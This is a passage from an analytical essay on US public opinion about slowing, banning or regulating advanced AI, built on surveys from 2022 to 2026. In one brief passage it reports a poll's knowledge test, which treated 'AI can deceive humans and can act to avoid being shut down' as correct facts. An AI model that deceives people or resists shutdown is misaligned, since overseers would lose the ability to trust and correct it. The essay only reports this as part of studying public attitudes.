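Bullock and colleagues used answers from the 2023 AIMS supplement to work out who supports restrictions on AI. They measured support for slowing AI and support for bans, each as the average of three answers on a seven-point scale. The questions about slowing AI covered public campaigns and government regulation. The questions about bans covered AGI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans, and sentient AI.

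They then tried to predict these scores from perceived risk and from three kinds of trust:

- trust in government, including whether it has the power to regulate AI
- trust in AI companies, including whether they put safety before profit and can control what they build
- trust in AI itself, meaning chatbots, language models, robots and game-playing programs

Age, gender, income, politics and other background traits explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in support. Adding trust raised this to 28% for slowing AI and 20% for bans, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46% for both. The table gives the results of this last step. Each figure is the change in support, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in the predictor among people alike on everything else in the model.

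| Predictor | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in government | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI itself | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Someone who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived risk (1.62 points on the seven-point scale) than an otherwise similar person would typically score about 0.8 points higher on support for slowing AI and one point higher on support for bans. No kind of trust was associated with nearly as large a difference.

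Bullock and colleagues conclude that people who trust the government favour regulation, but this holds only after the model adjusts for how much people trust AI companies and AI itself. Without that adjustment, trust in government had almost no correlation with support for slowing AI (−0.05) or for bans (−0.01). When they used only the question that asked directly about trust, the correlations were clearly negative, at −0.28 and −0.20. People who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies and AI, and people who trust those are less keen on restrictions.

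### Whether worry causes the support

All the answers came from a single survey, and Bullock and colleagues say they couldn't test what causes what. Fear of AI may well lead people to support a ban, but someone who already dislikes technology companies may support a ban for that reason and then find warnings about AI more convincing.

Some of the link may also come from people's habit of agreeing with survey statements, because agreeing raised the score on all four risk statements and all three ban statements. One of the three statements about slowing AI was reversed, so agreeing with it lowered the score, which partly cancels out the habit's effect. This could partly explain why perceived risk predicted support for bans better than support for slowing AI. Bullock and colleagues ran a standard check for this kind of problem and found no serious sign of it, but they describe the check as only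 suggestive.

The model doesn't include belief in arrival, but it gives a rough idea of how much that belief could matter. Suppose that deciding AGI is here raises people's perception of risk by 0.2 standard deviations. Even if the whole link between risk and support is causal, their support for slowing AI would rise by 0.2 × 0.49, or about 0.1 standard deviations. An effect that small is less than Menon and Zhang's experiment on timelines could reliably detect, so their finding of no effect on policy views doesn't rule it out. If the same people's trust in AI also rose by 0.2 standard deviations, their support for slowing AI would rise by only about 0.06.

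The model also reflects the politics of 2023. Before adjusting for risk, it showed that conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to support bans. Fortune reported that by October 2026, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Trust has changed less. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier but still a little higher than in 2023 and 2024.

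### Little room for support to grow

In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether companies that develop AI should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development. 86% of Americans said yes and 9% said no. The poll also found that 91% thought it important for the country to set up guardrails for AI, including 74% who thought it very important.

With support at 86%, believing that AGI has arrived can't raise support much. If a tenth of Americans believe it and all of them support the standards, then about 84% of everyone else must support them, a gap of 16 points. If 28% believe it, as in the 2023 Public First poll, the largest possible gap is 19 points. The belief could go with much lower support, however. The poll would still have found 86% if none of the tenth who believe it supported the standards and 96% of everyone else did.

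Support for stricter measures has more room to grow. In the same poll, 30% of people wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until safety evaluations were done, while 47% wanted them to slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of the poll's two other options or gave no answer. Someone who became convinced that AGI was here could go from wanting a slowdown to wanting a stop without changing their answer about safety standards.

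An earlier poll seems to show that even fear of extinction makes little difference to support for regulation. In March 2023, Public First asked Americans about a new agency to regulate AI models, similar to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Half supported it. Public First reported majority support in every group it examined, including those with different views of the risk of extinction.

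Public First's claim of majority support in every group can't be quite right if "majority" means more than half. The national figure is an average of the groups, so if over half of both men and women had supported the agency, the national figure would also have been over half. Either every group was very close to 50%, or Public First meant that supporters outnumbered opponents. In the second case, support might have been, for example, 65% among people who feared extinction and 45% among those who didn't. Support for an agency therefore wasn't confined to frightened people, but fear may still have made a difference.

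In the same poll, only 24% thought it was a good idea to ban new research into AI. Both results fit Bullock and colleagues' model. People can want AI inspected without fearing it, just as they can want medicines tested without fearing them, but it usually takes more fear to want a technology banned.

### How firm the support is

Polls can overstate support if people agree with whatever statement they are given. Anthis and colleagues checked for this in the AIMS supplement by including both a statement and its opposite. In the survey, 71.0% agreed with "I support government regulation that slows down AI development", and 36.7% agreed with the same statement with "oppose" in place of "support". These figures add up to 107.7%, so at least about 8% must have agreed with both.

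A simple correction is to average the share who agreed with the original statement and the share who disagreed with the reversed one. The second figure was 63.3%, which puts support for such regulation at about 67%. These percentages leave out people with no opinion. Counting everyone, about 64% agreed with the original statement, 26% disagreed and 9% had no opinion. A majority still supports regulation after either adjustment, and the Sentience Institute considers the evidence of public support for slowing AI clear.

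But many of these supporters don't seem to have thought AI was moving too fast. When Anthis and colleagues asked about the pace of development, 48.9% said it was too fast, 30.0% said it was fine, 18.6% weren't sure and 2.5% said it was too slow. So at least 15% of respondents backed regulation to slow AI down without saying it was moving too fast. Some may have been thinking of future AI, and others probably liked the idea of regulation and didn't think much about the word "slows".

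The same survey also found majority support for more drastic steps. Among people with an opinion, 62.9% supported banning AGI smarter than humans and 64.4% supported a global ban on the data centres that could train such systems. Both figures are far above the 24% who told Public First that banning new AI research was a good idea. The proposals differed, since a ban on research would also stop work on ordinary AI. It is also easier to agree with a single statement than to pick out a proposal as a good idea.

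The surrounding questions in a survey can also affect support for regulation. In the main 2023 AIMS survey, 61.5% of respondents supported a global ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 69.5% in a later supplement that focused more on risk. Anthis and colleagues suggest that the surrounding questions, the later date or chance could explain the difference. With samples of this size, chance alone is unlikely to produce an eight-point gap.

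In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, a proposal that pollsters tested especially thoroughly. YouGov first asked about the pause in a question that mentioned the letter's 1,000 signatories and their fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". A few days later, it randomly split respondents into three groups and asked each a different version of the question.

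| Version of the question | Support a pause | Oppose a pause |
|---|---|---|
| First poll: mentions the signatories' fears | 69% | 13% |
| Second poll: same wording as the first | 61% | 19% |
| Second poll: no arguments on either side | 57% | 22% |
| Second poll: signatories' fears and critics' replies | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect. However, each version went to only about 330 people, too few to distinguish an effect of up to seven points from chance. The largest change, an eight-point fall in support, came between two polls with identical wording. The second poll asked the question after a long series of others about human extinction, which one might expect to raise support. It also had a different sample, so we can't tell whether the earlier questions had any effect.

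Anthis and colleagues later repeated YouGov's original question and found 69.1% support for a pause. When they presented the critics' case instead of the signatories', support was 65.9%. A majority backed the pause under every wording, but the share ranged from 57% to 69% for reasons that had little to do with people's beliefs about AI. If believing that advanced AI has arrived also changes support, the effect would have to be fairly large to be distinguishable from this variation. Dreksler and colleagues also warn that poll results on AI depend heavily on how pollsters frame their questions.

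Support also holds up when pollsters mention a drawback. Quinnipiac told respondents that safety standards might slow development. In a Fox News poll reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach, and two in ten preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. These drawbacks affect companies or the nation, though. People might answer differently if regulation meant a smaller pension or losing a chatbot they use every day.

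### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made AI seem much more advanced to millions of people within a few months. If seeing AI as more advanced makes people want regulation, support should have been higher in 2023 than in 2022. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports surveys of local policymakers from both years.

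Support for regulating AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republican officials and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, which halved the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16. The two parties moved more similarly than the raw increases make it seem, because Democrats had less room to move. Only 25% of Democrats weren't in favour in 2022, and their nine-point rise is 36% of that. The Republicans' 25-point rise is 44% of the 57% who weren't in favour.

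The officials' expectations about what AI would do hardly changed, and neither did their support for specific policies. They came to want rules without expecting noticeably more harm, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people first notice how advanced AI is, then worry more, and then want rules. Perhaps ChatGPT turned AI from an obscure subject into one on which officials felt they ought to have a position, and supporting regulation is a natural position for someone in government. The political statements in Battiston and colleagues' experiment similarly changed the general demand for action more clearly than they changed views on particular policies.

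Hatz and colleagues surveyed different officials each year, so they can't show that any individual changed their mind. Support rose in both parties, so a different mix of Republicans and Democrats can't explain the whole rise, but the officials who chose to answer in 2023 may have been more interested in AI. The study also had no comparison group that had never heard of ChatGPT. The open letter and the political debate that followed it could have raised support as much as the technology did. No one asked the officials whether they thought human-level AI had arrived. In the AIMS surveys of the public, belief that some AI is sentient didn't change significantly between 2021 and 2023, so more support for regulation doesn't necessarily mean that more people believe advanced AI has arrived.

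### From preventing AGI to managing it

Believing that advanced AI has already arrived might change which rules people want, even if it doesn't change how many people want them. Someone who wanted a ban on building AGI, but now thinks companies have built it, can no longer hope to prevent it. They have to decide whether to demand that companies withdraw it, accept it under strict controls, or try to stop further development.

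The best evidence on this comes from a survey of 2,000 US adults in September and October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter and campaigns for limits on AI, published the results. In *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, the questions cover two kinds of system. Expert-level AI, a demanding version of AGI, matches skilled experts at a wide range of tasks and can independently pursue complex goals. Superhuman AI is essentially superintelligence.

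| View | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| It should never be developed | 17% | 30% |
| It should be developed only once it is safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| It should be developed through normal business or as fast as possible | 17% | 16% |
| It will be developed | 75% | 67% |
| Technical limits or governments will prevent it | 15% | 23% |

More people wanted to permanently rule out superhuman AI than expert-level AI. The descriptions may have contributed, because respondents read that critics warn of "significant risks" from expert-level AI but "extreme risks" from superhuman AI. They also read that many researchers think expert-level AI could lead to superhuman AI within weeks or months.

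If all these people became convinced that expert-level AI existed, the 17% who never wanted it would lose their preferred option. The 40% who wanted proof of safety first could still demand that proof before the AI was sold or given more power. Both groups could still oppose superhuman AI. Believing that advanced AI has arrived could therefore change which restrictions people want without making them less willing to support restrictions. In Politico's September 2026 poll, 48% chose to pause development because AI was already "good enough", which suggests that thinking AI is very capable can be a reason to support a pause.

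Many of the most popular rules also work whether or not AGI has arrived. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that 73% of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, and about as many wanted AI regulated like medicines, with extensive testing before release. A regulator can test each new model without deciding whether the last one was an AGI. The 64% who supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe could still support one after AGI arrived, because developers could still build more powerful systems.

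These results offer little sign that people give up on rules when they think advanced AI is inevitable. Bryson Gillette tested people on what AI could and couldn't already do, and grouped them by score. High scorers were more likely than low scorers to expect companies to develop expert-level AI (86% vs. 59%), and also more likely to say it should never be developed or should wait until it was safe (71% vs. 45%).

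The test may have helped produce this pattern. People earned points for knowing that AI can deceive humans and can act to avoid being shut down, and anyone who knows those things has a reason to be cautious. People who described themselves as advanced or expert in AI were more relaxed, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development. So did 52% of people who work in AI. Yet heavy regulation was the AI workers' most popular option, so at least a few of them must have supported opposing policies, as some respondents did in AIMS.

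Respondents could also say that expert-level AI already existed. Bryson Gillette's published results compare people by knowledge, AI use, party and age, but not by that answer. Comparing how those respondents and everyone else wanted AI governed would be the most direct test yet of whether believing such AI has arrived shifts people from wanting to prevent it to wanting to manage it. The comparison would also need to include their views on superhuman AI, since some may have accepted expert-level AI but opposed anything beyond it.

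### Why high support had not produced a law

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law regulating the most advanced AI systems, though Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) counted three major proposals. Plenty of popular ideas never become law in the United States, where a bill has to get through both chambers and past the president, and AI regulation also faces some particular obstacles.

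One reason public support may not lead to regulation is that few people vote on AI. Only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll put it among their top two issues. A member of Congress who opposes safety standards may disagree with 86% of the public and still lose hardly any votes. If half of that 6% would never have voted for the member anyway, only 3% of voters might switch over AI, and some of them may oppose regulation. Those votes could decide a close race, but they give politicians in safe seats little reason to act.

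Keeping AI under human control also competes with other goals. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults want the government to prioritise human control of AI, and about as many want it to prioritise protecting workers. Fortune adds that most also considered it highly important to limit environmental harm and grow the economy, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. When people want this many things from AI policy, politicians can choose the ones they already prefer. President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage, although slightly less than half of the public considered competing with China highly important.

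Both parties also have little to gain by taking up the issue. In the same poll, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but few people thought that either party would handle it better. Voters would punish a party over AI only if they believed the alternative was better.

There is also little agreement on who should regulate AI. Balara found this among voters who overwhelmingly favoured caution, and Dreksler and colleagues' review of earlier polls found general support for regulation but low to middling trust in both companies and governments. According to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% of voters had little or no confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that had barely changed since 2023. Supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were among the few groups in which most people were confident (57%),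 although Trump doesn't want to slow AI down.

We can't tell from polls how much each of these obstacles matters, or whether Congress would have acted if voters had cared more. Of these obstacles, low priority seems the most likely to change if people believe AGI has arrived, because most people already support safety standards but few rank AI among their top concerns. Someone who decides that AGI is already here may stop thinking of AI as a problem for a later election. Or they may still worry more about prices and hospital bills, and vote as they did before.
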